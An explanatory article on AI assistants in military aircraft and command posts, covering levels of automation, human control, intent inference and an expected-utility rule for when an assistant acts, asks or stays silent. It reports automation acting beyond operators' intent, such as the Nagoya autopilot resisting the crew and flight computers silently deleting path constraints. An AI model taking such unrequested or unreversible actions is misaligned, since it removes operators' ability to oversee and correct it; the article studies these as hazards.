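# Autonomy and Initiative of AI Assistants in Networked Military Forces under Human Control

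## What are these assistants, and what do autonomy, initiative and human control mean?

An AI assistant, in the military sense, is software that supports an operator by giving information, proposing a course of action, or acting. Armed forces put such software in aircraft, armoured vehicles, ships and headquarters, mostly because the people there have too much to attend to. A crew today receives data from its own sensors and those of other units, and it may also have to direct uncrewed aircraft or vehicles on the same mission, which is called crewed-uncrewed teaming (manned-unmanned teaming in older texts). An assistant that waits for instructions adds to the crew's work, but one that acts without them may do something its operator did not want, which can kill people. Much of the technical and legal argument about these systems is about how much they should initiate without being asked, and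 how people keep control when they do.

The label "AI" helps little in that argument. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems that militaries call AI and argues that an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. The term covers both software that learned its behaviour from data and software that follows rules engineers wrote by hand. It is more useful to classify the software by where it sits and whom it serves, which gives three kinds.

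### Three kinds of software on one network

An assistant that works alongside a crew runs in the cockpit or vehicle. It receives the same sensor data as the crew, has a copy of the mission plan, and tracks the crew's control inputs. These assistants vary from simple ones that tidy a display to more ambitious ones called associate systems, which cover about the same range of tasks as a human crew member and can take the initiative, but generally follow the human's lead. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental helicopter system of the 1990s, is a well-known associate system.

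Mission autonomy software runs on an uncrewed platform, so it has nobody on board to assist. It turns a tactical order, such as "search that valley", into manoeuvres and tasks for sensors or weapons. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a framework from a US airpower think tank, groups the software's functions by analogy with a combat pilot's work. Core functions keep the aircraft flying and navigating. Mission functions manage the sensors, release weapons and perform tactics, while teaming functions coordinate the aircraft with others, crewed or uncrewed. The title reflects Penney and colleagues' view that too many people in defence treat autonomy as a magic dust to sprinkle over hard problems. The US Air Force is testing mission autonomy software on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters.

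In a command post, the assistant serves a staff, and its output can move many units at once. Such decision support systems date back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees, according to Wood and colleagues. Newer ones use machine learning to pick out vehicles in imagery or search intercepted messages, and vendors advertise language models that draft the briefing. One product, Palantir's MetaConstellation, merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. It can notify users when the data satisfy a rule they have set, and users can ask it questions in plain English. This description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues remark that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without much scrutiny.

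Data links join the three. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft detects a vehicle. Its software sends the position over the link, the assistant in the helicopter adds it to the crew's map and proposes a closer look, and the crew approves. The order goes back to the aircraft, whose mission autonomy software works out the flight path. The detection also updates the command post's picture, and an assistant there may alert another unit. A NATO standard, STANAG 4586, grades a crew's control of an uncrewed aircraft from level 1, where they receive its data indirectly, to level 5, where they control everything, including launch and recovery. The network gives each assistant more information, but it also spreads errors. A wrong identification by one aircraft can appear on another unit's screen minutes later, displayed as if it were certain.

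### Autonomy and initiative

Writers on the subject often conflate autonomy and initiative. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction. Initiative is starting something without being asked, whether that is a display change, a proposal, an action or a change of plan.

Autonomy and initiative can occur separately. A reconnaissance drone that takes off, follows its route, corrects for wind and lands with nobody at the controls has a good deal of autonomy. If it passes an unexpected radar and carries on because no one gave it orders about radars, it has no initiative. An airliner's ground proximity warning system has initiative without autonomy. It warns the pilots, unasked, that the aircraft is about to hit terrain, but it cannot move the control surfaces, so the pilots have to avoid the terrain themselves.

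The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US civil aviation regulator's human-factors standard, defines the older term "automation" as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. This definition covers who does the job but not who decides that it should begin. Human-factors researchers use a closer term, "invocation authority", for who may start a change in how work is divided between person and machine. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a study of systems that reassign tasks during work, compared two levels. Under "suggestion", the computer recommends taking over a task or handing it back, and the operator has to accept before the change happens. Under "mandate", the computer makes the change itself.

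Two grades are too few for an assistant that does more than swap tasks. A ladder of five rungs covers most of what such systems start unasked:

1. Rearrange information. The assistant brings a threat map to the front of the display, or removes symbols that seem irrelevant.
2. Alert. It draws the operator's attention to something, such as a fuel state that no longer allows the planned return.
3. Propose. It puts forward a particular action, perhaps a new route, and waits for an answer.
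4. Act and report. It does the thing and then informs the operator.
5. Change the plan. It alters what later actions are for, by dropping a search area, for instance, or giving an aircraft a different job.

On higher rungs of the ladder, the machine makes more of the choice, but a higher rung is not always more dangerous. On the lowest rung, the machine changes what the display shows. Nobody approves these changes in advance, and it is hard to notice what has vanished from the screen. Wood and colleagues list framing effects among the basic hazards of decision support: the way a system presents a choice can undermine careful thought about it, even when every item on the screen is true.

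The top rung doesn't require sophisticated software either. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review by a US Air Force major, describes flight management computers in airliners that delete all the current vertical constraints on a flight path when the crew enters a different landing runway. The designers reasoned that the old constraints might no longer be appropriate. Pilots often fail to notice the deletion because they don't expect it and so don't check for it. The crew asks only for a new runway, but software that hardly anyone would call an AI also changes the plan, with no effective report.

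### Levels of automation, and stages

The best-known attempt to measure how much a machine does comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms on search and recovery tasks. Their interest was in supervisory control, where a computer on the vehicle handles short stretches of work by itself while a person sets the goals, monitors, and from time to time reprograms it or takes over. A ten-level scale came out of that report. In the simplified form that later writers mostly use, it runs as follows:

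1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own program selects that.
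10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 2 to level 4, the number of options shrinks. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the human does nothing, and from level 7 to level 9 the machine's action stays the same but the human learns less about it. The scale does not measure initiative. A level 4 assistant might suggest a route when the pilot presses a button, or might do so unprompted. Critics have also objected that a single line can only show machine control increasing as human control decreases, whereas a person and a computer can work on one task together and both do a lot. In 2000, Sheridan himself expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

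A better-known fix, published the same year in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The stages resemble the observe, orient, decide and act loop that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd made popular among soldiers. Wood and colleagues use Boyd's loop to show where decision support fits: such systems mostly help people observe and orient, and then rank the options for a decision.

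One system can have a different level at each stage. An assistant in a helicopter, for example, might collect radar warnings from every aircraft in the group with no human involvement, which is near the top of the scale for acquiring information. It might also rank the threats by itself. At the decision stage it suggests one escape route (level 4), and at the action stage it does nothing, since the pilot flies. The flare dispenser on the same helicopter can have a different profile. In automatic mode it fires as soon as its sensors register an approaching missile, because waiting for human approval would take too long.

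Designers have reasons to set different levels of automation at different stages. Errors at the action stage are usually harder to undo, since a crew can discount a doubtful symbol on a map but cannot call back a missile. The stages also affect one another. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. An officer who has not gathered or sorted the information relies on somebody else's summary, so the level of automation at the decision stage overstates how much that officer decides.

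Informed people have not agreed on which stages of a task best tolerate machine initiative. One view is that machines should have wide freedom in handling information but little in making decisions. The hypothesis in the study of invocation authority was different: mandated changes would suit information analysis and decision making, while acquiring information and carrying out actions would go better under partial human control. This was a hypothesis rather than a finding, and it concerns who reassigns the work, not who approves a strike.

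A system can also be divided by function instead of by stage. Penney and colleagues assign five levels of autonomy separately to the core, mission and teaming functions of an uncrewed aircraft. Under this scheme, an aircraft could have a high level of autonomy for flying and navigating but a low level for handling weapons. The claim that a drone "has level 4 autonomy" therefore means little unless the speaker names the scale and the function.

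### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers more often describe control by the human's role in the machine's action. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot complete an action until a person does something, such as pressing a button to approve it. A human is on the loop when the machine acts without waiting for approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene in the action, either because nobody is watching or because there isn't time. These terms appear most often in debates about weapons, though US weapons policy words its requirement differently, as appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

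Two terms from aviation describe the rules for a particular action. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a human approves (level 5 on the ten-level scale). Under management by exception, it acts unless a human stops it. The clearest example is level 6, which gives the human a limited time to veto the action. If the operator is busy, distracted or dead and doesn't respond, the machine will act under management by exception but not under management by consent.

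*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly favoured management by consent over management by exception, most often citing control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low task criticality moved them towards exception. Just over 78% had at some time been surprised by what their automation did. These are the stated preferences of airline crews, who rarely come under fire. For a military crew, a sudden threat adds time pressure and workload, which favour exception, but it also makes the task highly critical, which favours consent.

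A person on the loop can also lack real control. On 24 April 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, in Japan, inadvertently engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the ground. The crew kept trying to land while the autopilot trimmed the nose up. According to Olson, the autopilot's design at that time did not let the pilots override it with opposing pressure on the stick, and they did not work out that they had to disengage it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Two trained pilots were supervising the autopilot throughout, but their supervision could have helped only if they had understood what it was doing and known how to stop it while the aircraft still had enough height. Similarly, a veto window gives a person no real control if it is shorter than the time they need to read the message.

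People also exercise control before a system acts. Olson takes from Sheridan five roles for the human supervisor: planning, teaching the system by giving it targets and instructions, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Planning and teaching come first, and in a military system they include setting authority limits, which are rules on which actions an assistant may take, under what conditions and with whose approval. A flare dispenser fires with no human in the loop, but someone decided to arm it and chose the setting. Whether this advance control is enough depends on how well the person who set the rule foresaw the situation in which the machine would apply it.

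### Two minutes and a radar

An invented but ordinary case illustrates these terms. A scout helicopter has a crew of two. The pilot flies, and the aircraft commander directs three uncrewed aircraft. One flies several kilometres ahead with cameras and a radio receiver, one carries a jammer, and one carries missiles. A command post follows the mission over the data link, and transport helicopters are due through the same valley in twenty minutes. Then the leading uncrewed aircraft detects an air-defence radar that no one had on the map. The helicopter is flying at about 220 kilometres an hour, and in roughly seven kilometres, or about two minutes, it will be within range of the missiles that such a radar normally guides.

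Several decisions now arise at once, and they belong to different people.

| Decision | Who makes it | What software could start unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the radar real, and what type is it? | The aircraft commander | Bring up the threat map, sound an alert, name the likely type |
| Where does the helicopter go? | The pilot | Propose a route behind the nearest ridge |
| What do the three uncrewed aircraft do? | The aircraft commander | Propose new tasks, or send the leading aircraft for a second look and report it |
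| Does anyone jam or attack the radar? | The aircraft commander if the command post has delegated that authority, otherwise the command post | Propose it; go further only where an authority limit expressly allows |
| Does the mission continue, and what happens to the transports? | The command post | Alert the transports, propose a delay or another route |

If the assistant put all five questions to the aircraft commander for consent, the commander would have 24 seconds for each and no time to look outside. Management by exception would free that time, but a commander absorbed in one question would approve the other four actions by default, and some of them cannot be undone. For example, once a jammer starts transmitting, the enemy knows that someone is there.

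The answers also depend on one another. The pilot's safest move is probably to drop behind the ridge, which the pilot can do in seconds without consulting anybody. But the ridge that hides the helicopter from the radar may also block its link to the three uncrewed aircraft. If it does, the mission autonomy software on each aircraft can use only its last orders and the authority limits loaded before take-off.

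## How does an assistant work out what its operator needs?

Suppose the pilot of that scout helicopter turns hard towards the ridge. The pilot may be escaping the radar, moving to a position from which to attack it, or avoiding a power line, and each calls for different information on the displays. Asking the pilot which it is would take up attention when the pilot has least to spare. McCoy, in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, gives limited time and high workload as the main reasons for software to work out a fighter pilot's intent by itself. Engineers use the term intent inference for working out an operator's current goal from the operator's actions, the mission plan and the situation.

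### From fighters to helicopters

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the first large attempt, the Pilot's Associate, in the mid-1980s. It was for single-seat fighters, whose pilots have nobody to share the work with. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) puts the two parallel contracts, to Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas, at about $40 million each. By 1991 both companies had demonstrated a full mission in simulation.

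The software was a set of cooperating expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from specialists. *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes an early version with four of them: a situation assessor, a mission planner, a controller that integrated the others, and a manager for the information in the cockpit. To infer the pilot's goal from the pilot's actions, the software used a plan-goal graph, which linked each action to the plans it could belong to and each plan to the mission goals it could serve. It used the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities to rule goals out. DARPA also wanted pilots to be able to talk to such systems. One of its targets was real-time understanding of 500 spoken words in a noisy environment, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

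The US Army then applied the approach to two-pilot attack and scout helicopters in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million project. The fullest description is in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999), a paper by engineers at Honeywell and Boeing, which helped build the system.

The helicopter's software had two layers. The lower layer ran advanced sensors, communications and targeting systems, each of which did a single job without taking account of what the crew was trying to do. The upper layer, the associate itself, merged reports from many sources into one picture, assessed the enemy and the health of the aircraft, and ran six planners, one each for routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. Another module in this layer, the Cockpit Information Manager, selected what the two pilots saw.

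These modules drew on two shared records. The Context Model held the software's current estimate of the state of the aircraft and the world. The Task Network held essentially every task a crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative methods for each. The designers fitted it to the day's mission plan before take-off. Each task had start and end conditions, and a pilot's action or a change in the Context Model could satisfy these, so at any moment the network listed the tasks that were finished, under way or expected.

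For an uneventful flight that is nearly enough, since a crew that keeps to the plan triggers the tasks in order. The Crew Intent Estimator handled departures from the plan. It compared the pilots' actions and outside events with the plans in the network, and estimated whether the crew was still following the mission or had taken up another goal. If the crew had taken up another goal, it revised the list of active tasks.

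### From an evasive turn to a new display

Miller's example covers about two minutes of a reconnaissance mission. The crew is flying towards enemy territory, a task called Ingress, and meets a threat that nobody expected. If the sensors detect the threat, the detection itself starts a task called Actions on Contact, the crew's drill for such an encounter. But the sensors of the 1990s could not detect everything, and Miller gives small arms fire as a case. When soldiers fire rifles at the helicopter, nothing changes in the Context Model. The only evidence is what the pilots do, and the inference then runs like this:

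1. The pilot manoeuvres evasively, the crew swings a weapon round, and there is a burst of radio traffic.
2. The estimator compares these actions with its templates, which are stored patterns of the actions that normally make up a plan. This technique is a form of plan recognition. A turn or a radio call means little alone, but the combination fits the template for Actions on Contact.
3. The estimator marks Actions on Contact as active. With it come its subtasks: a manoeuvre that makes the helicopter harder to detect, a sensor scan to find out what the threat is, and a spot report to headquarters.
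4. The Cockpit Information Manager looks up which information these tasks require, in order of priority. On the map it removes routes and phase lines and puts threat symbols in their place, then zooms in on the area around the threat. Each pilot's three screens now generally show a sensor page, the map and a flight page.
5. The crew decides to fight. The estimator infers an Attack task, and a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page. A window explaining the recommended firing position opens where it hides only the less important symbols.

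The manager chose among known pages and positions. Miller considered a truly novel layout unacceptable because pilots train on fixed formats. The manager scored every candidate layout, and the score got worse if the layout left an information need unmet, broke with the pilots' expectations or raised their estimated workload. If time remained, the manager tried to find a layout with a better score.

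The crew could see little of this except four small LED buttons at the upper right of each pilot's instrument panel. The buttons showed, in text, the inferred mission context and the most important task for the pilot, for the copilot and for the associate itself. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and enter a different task. The buttons were new in associate systems, and they solve part of the problem of asking questions in the cockpit because the software guesses without interrupting anyone and a pilot needs to spend time on the guess only if it is wrong.

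### What eight pilots thought of it

In February and March 1998, four two-pilot crews flew the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. The pilots first had an average of 13.9 hours of classes and 10.8 hours in the simulator. People played the command post, the friendly artillery and up to three accompanying helicopters, and orders changed during the missions. Every crew flew 14 short scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes, each built around a particular behaviour of the system, and four full missions of an hour or more. They flew half of the scenarios and half of the missions with the associate, and the rest with only the lower layer of equipment, in an order that balanced out the effects of practice.

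The pilots answered questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the tests, the developers had set a pass mark of 3.5 for the four display behaviours: choosing pages, choosing symbols, placing windows, and moving and zooming the map. Three of the four passed. On average, pilots reported correcting the display between "seldom" and "now and then", and they had notably less trouble with the choice of symbols. Placing windows and zooming the map were listed for improvement. Pilots rated the usefulness of the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4, although some complained of too little training in using them. Crews could switch off any of the behaviours on a settings page, but all eight pilots left everything on during the full missions.

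Intent estimation did less well. For budget reasons, the developers had implemented it only for Actions on Contact and had left out the allocation of tasks between crew and software. Pilots rated how often it started the task when it should at 4.15, slightly above "frequently", and how often it raised false alarms at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". In the false alarms, the software rearranged the displays for a fight when the crew meant to carry on past a threat. Miller also lists deliberate attacks as a weak point. The template has trouble telling them from responses to surprise fire because the crew manoeuvres, aims and talks on the radio in much the same way in both.

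Pilots reported a lower workload with the associate. Their average score on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean heavier work, was 46 with it and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. Among the published components, time pressure fell the most, from 62 to 46. Pilots also rated their effectiveness at missions such as area reconnaissance more than half a point higher on the five-point scale.

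These results come from the companies that built the system and are based on pilots' impressions. The 4.15 rating reflects how often pilots felt the software was right, but nobody counted how often it was. The comparison also switched the whole upper layer on or off, including the planners and the merged picture of the battlefield, so the fall in workload can't be credited to intent inference in particular. The study does support the narrower conclusion that trained pilots tolerated a system that sometimes misread them. Miller suggests that the four buttons and the system's predictability may explain why.

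The system then flew on a modified Apache Longbow. Boeing (1999) reported more than 90 flight hours by July of that year, with about 50 more planned, and said the technology needed further tests before it could be fielded. Lopez, of the magazine *Flight International*, reported that the system flew more than 91 sorties in two months at the Army's Yuma test range and that the Army planned to fit it to upgraded Apaches. Boeing engineers Benes and Robertson described the simulation in *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*, and Robertson described the flights in *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*. The flight hours and sorties show that the software ran on a real helicopter, but they don't measure how often it inferred the right task.

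### Keeping several explanations open

Because a template either fits or doesn't, templates suit clear cases better than doubtful ones. Another approach gives each possible goal a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988), a technical memorandum for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a prototype that did this for three competing pilot goals, using the phase of flight, the pilot's activity and radar findings as evidence.

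The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal after an action is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the action under that goal. In the scout helicopter example, with invented numbers, the software initially assigns 90% to the pilot continuing along the route, 5% to reacting to a threat and 5% to moving to attack. The probability of a hard turn is 2% if the pilot is continuing, 60% if reacting and 24% if attacking. Multiplying gives 0.018, 0.030 and 0.012, and dividing each by their sum gives the second column below. The third column repeats the step after a weapon swings round, for which the probabilities are 2%, 30% and 72%.

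| Goal | Before the turn | After the turn | After the weapon moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the route | 90% | 30% | 2% |
| React to a threat | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Move to attack | 5% | 20% | 48% |

After two observations, the software can calculate that the pilot has almost certainly left the plan, but that defending and attacking are almost equally likely. The 1998 templates had the same problem, but here the probabilities show the near tie, so the software can hold back or choose a display that serves both goals. However, someone has to supply the probabilities, and data on how pilots behave under fire are scarce.

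Later work extends the calculation from single actions to sequences. In *Intent Recognition on Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, Grace built a library of manoeuvres and steady flight states and used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how unseen states follow one another and produce observable data. An algorithm uses this model to pick the flight path the pilot is most likely following.

### Estimating workload

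An assistant needs to know how well its operator is coping as well as what the operator's goal is. Two pilots can have the same goal while one is coping easily and the other is about to forget the landing gear. Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich have long worked on assistants that take this into account. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) argued for one because cockpits supply ever more information to people whose mental capacity stays the same. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) explains how a newer assistant estimates the workload of a helicopter crew that also directs several uncrewed aircraft.

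The system monitors a person's button presses, control inputs, gaze and speech. It then uses a model of all the crew's tasks to work out which tasks would produce that behaviour. For instance, if a pilot's gaze rests on the helicopter's symbol on the map, the pilot is probably checking the aircraft's position.

Each task in the model has a demand vector, a list of eight numbers for the mental resources it takes up. Six cover seeing, hearing and thinking, each in a spatial and a verbal form, and the other two cover responding by hand and by voice. When someone does several tasks at once, the software adds up the demands, plus a penalty for conflicts between tasks. Two tasks that both need the eyes conflict more than one that needs the eyes and one that needs the ears. Unlike a single workload score, the result shows which resource is overloaded and which tasks are responsible.

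The software can also run the same calculation ahead of time. It breaks the mission plan into small tasks, places them on a timeline and simulates the demand minute by minute. Where the total exceeds a threshold, it predicts a workload peak. It also compares the timeline with what the crew has done, and treats a planned task as neglected if nobody has carried it out on time.

One flight in the Munich simulator illustrates both parts. A heavily loaded helicopter took off from a landing zone with enemy troops approaching from the south. The pilot had to exceed the normal power limit and prepare for a sharp turn, and had not yet completed the after-take-off checklist, which also activates the electronic warfare system. Eye tracking showed the pilot checking the helicopter's position on the map, which, like flying the take-off, put heavy demands on spatial vision. The software classified this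 as a workload peak and completed the checklist itself. The pilot rated the intervention 6 out of 7 for support. The estimate does not determine when a machine should take such a step rather than give a reminder.

Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 interventions with the military helicopter pilots who had experienced them. The pilots felt supported in 84% of the cases and found 87% of the interventions useful, but clearly understood the type of intervention in only 78%. Brand and Schulte also say that the system prevented the total loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. The study had few pilots and no comparison flights without the assistant. It also doesn't report how often the software identified the crew's activity correctly. The pilots' ratings don't establish this, because a pilot can be grateful for a completed checklist even if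 the software misidentified why it was undone.

Other researchers measure the operator's body directly, using signals such as heart rate or the brain's electrical activity, because the body can show strain before any task goes wrong. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project, which began reporting around 2001, was an early example and made physiological assessment a core part of its design. Most associate systems of the time made little use of such sensors, partly because the technology wasn't ready.

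But strain is hard to interpret without knowing the task. Miller and Dorneich point out that agitation and hard thinking are normal in some tasks, so a calm pilot is not always the right target. They also warn that if the software takes over part of the work when the sensors show overload, the pilot's readings improve because there is less work to do. Software that relies on the readings alone may then hand the work back while the situation is still more than the pilot can manage. The remedy is to combine the sensors with a task model such as the one in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

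### Assistants with language models

Newer cockpit assistants often rely on pilots to ask for what they need instead of inferring it. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes one that runs on an iPad and has been tested by Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. A pilot who sees an unfamiliar warning light would normally leaf through checklists and manuals, but the assistant returns guidance within seconds.

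The team tested rare and cascading failures in a moving simulator because they are too dangerous to stage in the air. Then 24 test pilots flew two scenarios in a Learjet 25 business jet, with and without the assistant, to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of obscure faults. In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results, so the trial has not yet shown a benefit. A newer version of the assistant can talk to the pilot and process images.

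The same laboratory has built a version that depends less on the pilot's question. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a flight simulator and feeds it live flight data and weather as well as the manuals. The state of the aircraft then narrows down what the pilot is likely to need. For example, a loss of oil pressure points to one part of the manual whether or not anyone asks about it. This works better for emergencies than for tactics, because the data show a failing engine but may not reflect a commander's change of mind.

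Retrieving relevant text is a weak point for these assistants. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, asked three Brazilian fighter pilots to rate an assistant that works without a network connection, which is useful because a military aircraft may lose its link. The pilots scored its answers to five tactical questions between 4.00 and 4.40 out of 5, depending on the language model, but were less satisfied with the relevance of the text it retrieved. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tested language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, found that the models left out steps over repeated runs. They also sometimes applied general aviation knowledge where the particular aircraft required something else, so an answer can fit the pilot's question and still be wrong for that aircraft.

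Language models also help with inference itself, mostly by turning speech into input that older methods can use. At airfields without a control tower, pilots announce their intentions by radio in loose, abbreviated phrases. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) passes each call through speech recognition and then a language model, which assigns it one of a fixed set of intent labels. The labels improved an autonomous aircraft's predictions of where other aircraft were going. The set includes "insufficient information", which the model can assign instead of guessing. Such an option would have helped the 1998 estimator when a crew flew past a threat.

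### How inference goes wrong

When a crew tries a tactic for which no template exists, the software may find no match or choose the nearest wrong one. Researchers usually respond by enlarging the library of templates, but an enemy has every reason to create situations that are not in it. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023), another proposal for crews directing uncrewed aircraft, addresses the related problem that many assistants depend on a plan made in advance and can no longer help when events make it obsolete. It proposes giving the software the rules of the domain instead of finished plans. The software works out which sequences of actions would make sense for each goal and compares them with what the pilot is doing. It can therefore recognise a listed goal when the pilot pursues it in an unfamiliar way, but it would still miss a goal that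 nobody listed.

A language model can consider goals that no engineer wrote down, but it has no better evidence than earlier methods did. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) reviews the field from Bayesian methods to language models, and observes that all of them resolve ambiguity by inferring from the earlier actions and instructions they already have. If the pilot turned because of a cable that no sensor picked up, that data won't contain the reason.

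Deliberate departures from the plan are hard to handle because they resemble mistakes from outside. Brand and Schulte's system counts a planned task as neglected if it isn't done in time, though they acknowledge that a crew may deviate from the plan on purpose. In the take-off described above, the landing lights were off because the pilot had landed without them in a threatened area. Software that followed the standard procedure might have treated the lights as forgotten, and switching them on would have revealed the helicopter's position to the enemy. In the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the crew could correct such a misunderstanding by telling the system, in effect, that they did not intend to attack and that it should stop helping them do so.

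Bad sensor data can do more damage than a wrong template, since it enters the process earlier. In the Army's system, a detected threat started Actions on Contact automatically. A false detection, perhaps sent over the data link by another aircraft, would therefore replace the navigation symbols on the map with a threat that isn't there. A pilot seeing this will probably take evasive action, and the estimator would count that manoeuvre as confirmation. To prevent this loop, the software has to track which actions were responses to its own displays.

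Finally, crew members may have different intents. In the scout helicopter, the pilot may want to get behind the ridge while the aircraft commander wants to stay in view of the three uncrewed aircraft. Both goals are sensible, and an average would describe neither. The Army's four buttons listed the pilot's and copilot's tasks separately, which helps when they have different tasks but agree on the mission. If they disagree about the mission, a single line for the mission context can reflect only one of their views. In *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots*, Dehais, Goudou and colleagues cite accident analyses and experiments in which conflicts between pilot and copilot, or between crew and system, disrupted the crew's thinking. So the software's estimate of the crew's intent is likely to be worst during a conflict, when the crew is also least able to correct it.

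After several accidents in which people and cockpit automation had pursued conflicting goals, Cha and Funk (1997), in *Communicating pilot goals to an intelligent cockpit aiding system*, had pilots tell the aid their goals directly. Miller and Dorneich likewise warn designers against relying too heavily on inferred intent. Declared goals avoid much of the guesswork, but they go out of date as soon as the situation changes, and a crew under fire may not have time to declare new ones.

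## When should an assistant act, suggest or stay silent?

Even with an estimate of what an operator wants, an assistant must still decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. If it puts the chance that an aircraft commander wants a jammer switched on at 50%, any of the three could be a mistake. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposes choosing by expected utility. For each option, the assistant multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the option with the highest total. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the computer can start the next step.

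Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had office work in mind. He tested the idea in LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Turning on a jammer when the user doesn't want it does far more harm than opening a calendar, but the same calculation applies to both because it takes the harm into account.

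### The calculation

Let p be the probability that the operator wants the action, given the evidence so far. It comes from intent inference. The calculation also needs a utility, which is a number for how good or bad the result is, for each of four outcomes. The assistant either acts or stays silent, and in each case the operator either wanted the action or didn't. Then:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

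value of silence = p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)

Asking has a similar line of its own. Only the differences between the options affect the choice, so it is simpler to score silence as zero and measure the other two against it. That leaves three quantities:

- B, the benefit of a wanted action compared with staying silent when the operator wanted it.
- C, the cost of an unwanted action compared with staying silent when the operator didn't want it.
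- Q, the cost of asking, which is mostly the operator's attention.

For now, we assume that the operator answers at once and correctly, and that the assistant then does as the operator says. Silence is worth 0, asking is worth pB − Q, and acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C. Asking and acting both secure the benefit if the operator wants the action, but asking always subtracts Q, while acting subtracts C only if the operator doesn't want the action.

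Comparing the options in pairs gives the thresholds:

- Asking beats silence when pB − Q > 0, so when p > Q/B.
- Acting beats asking when (1 − p)C < Q, so when p > 1 − Q/C.
- Acting beats silence when pB > (1 − p)C, so when p > C/(B + C).

Asking is the best option in some range only if Q/B < 1 − Q/C, or equivalently Q < BC/(B + C). If Q is larger than that, the assistant never asks, and only the threshold between silence and action matters.

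### A jammer and a map

Suppose a radar has just appeared ahead of the scout helicopter, and the assistant could start the jammer on one of the uncrewed aircraft. For illustration, say jamming gains 5 points if the commander wants it and loses 20 if not, because it alerts the enemy. Asking first loses 1 point. If p is the probability that the commander wants jamming, the assistant should stay silent when p is below 1/5 = 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act without asking only when p is above 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. At p = 0.9, the expected value is 2.5 points for acting, 0 for silence and 3.5 for asking, so the assistant should ask.

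The assistant could also bring the threat map to the front of the pilot's display. Suppose this gains 3 if the pilot wants it and loses 1 if not, since the pilot can restore the old page with a button. As before, asking a question loses 1, so it takes as much attention as undoing the mistake. BC/(B + C) is 3/4, which is less than the 1 lost by asking, so the assistant never asks. It changes the display when p is above 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25.

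So at p = 0.5, the same software should change the map silently but ask about the jammer. An assistant that used one confidence threshold for every action would handle at least one of these cases wrongly.

### Delay and overload

As the helicopter approaches the range of the radar's missiles, staying silent does more harm if the commander wants the jammer, so B rises. If B doubles to 10, the assistant starts asking at 0.1 instead of 0.2, but it still acts only above 0.95. The threshold for acting doesn't depend on B because asking would secure the same benefit as acting.

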